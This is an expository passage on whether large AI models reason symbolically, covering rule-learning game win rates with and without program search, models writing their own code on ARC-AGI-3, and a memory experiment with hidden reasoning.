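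The models of mid-2026, since replaced by newer ones, made poor use of the chance to propose their own scenes. In a version with written scene descriptions, the scenes that GPT-5-mini proposed after about the tenth example gave it almost no new information. A program that built random scenes learned more. On a subset of six rules, people won 73% of their games and GPT-5-mini won 40%. The table shows the percentage of all 22 games that each model won, with and without VLP's program search.

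| Model | Direct | Program search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.2 | 36.4 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 18.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 4.5 | 31.8 |

Program search helped the models that did badly without it and hurt the two that did best. The figures are rough because there were so few games (Gemini won ten games without the search and eight with it), but they don't support a general rule that adding a symbolic step improves a large model. Accuracy on individual scenes also didn't show which players had found the rule. A system that kept a weighted list of possible rules predicted 75% of the labels correctly, the most of any player, but won only 14% of its games.

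### When the model writes the program

People designed the symbolic part of VLP, but the strongest models now produce something similar themselves. ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model took notes during the games in its own shorthand, recording positions, rules and planned moves. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

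Coding agents (models that write and run programs) have done well on visual tasks in other tests. In *Solve Vision with Code* (2026), three agents averaged between 0.89 and 0.92 out of 1 over 100 tasks. Two of the three got a perfect score on a puzzle modelled on Raven's matrices, in which the missing picture has to continue a pattern.

One can reasonably call this a success of scale. Nobody gave GPT-6 Astra a vocabulary for mazes or a search procedure for rules, and its shorthand is the output of a neural network, just as an English sentence would be. An engineer who can afford a very large model would not need to build a symbolic module. De Olim Gaul and colleagues explicitly exempted large models from their claim, so this success wouldn't contradict them.

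But the case for symbols is strong if the question is how the system reaches its answer. A program that tracks guards and walls applies explicit rules to named objects, and a computer executes those rules exactly, whoever wrote them. A purely neural classifier has no named objects or explicit rules. On this view, training a large network is an expensive way to get a symbolic reasoner.

A system can be called both neural and symbolic when each part does something the other can't. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a proposed rule into a program with adjustable numbers, and a separate procedure fits those numbers to the pictures. VLP with the smaller models is another example, because its search needed a network to describe the scenes first. In its announcement of an October 2026 research meeting, ARC Prize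 described frontier systems as increasingly "neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic".

An experiment could make the question depend less on definitions by giving the same model the same pictures with and without permission to write notes or code. ARC Prize ran similar tests but varied the model's memory instead. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only its visible notes, and up to 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The network was the same in both cases, so parameters and pretraining don't explain the difference. It's unclear whether symbolic reasoning does, because nobody outside OpenAI can see what form the hidden reasoning takes.
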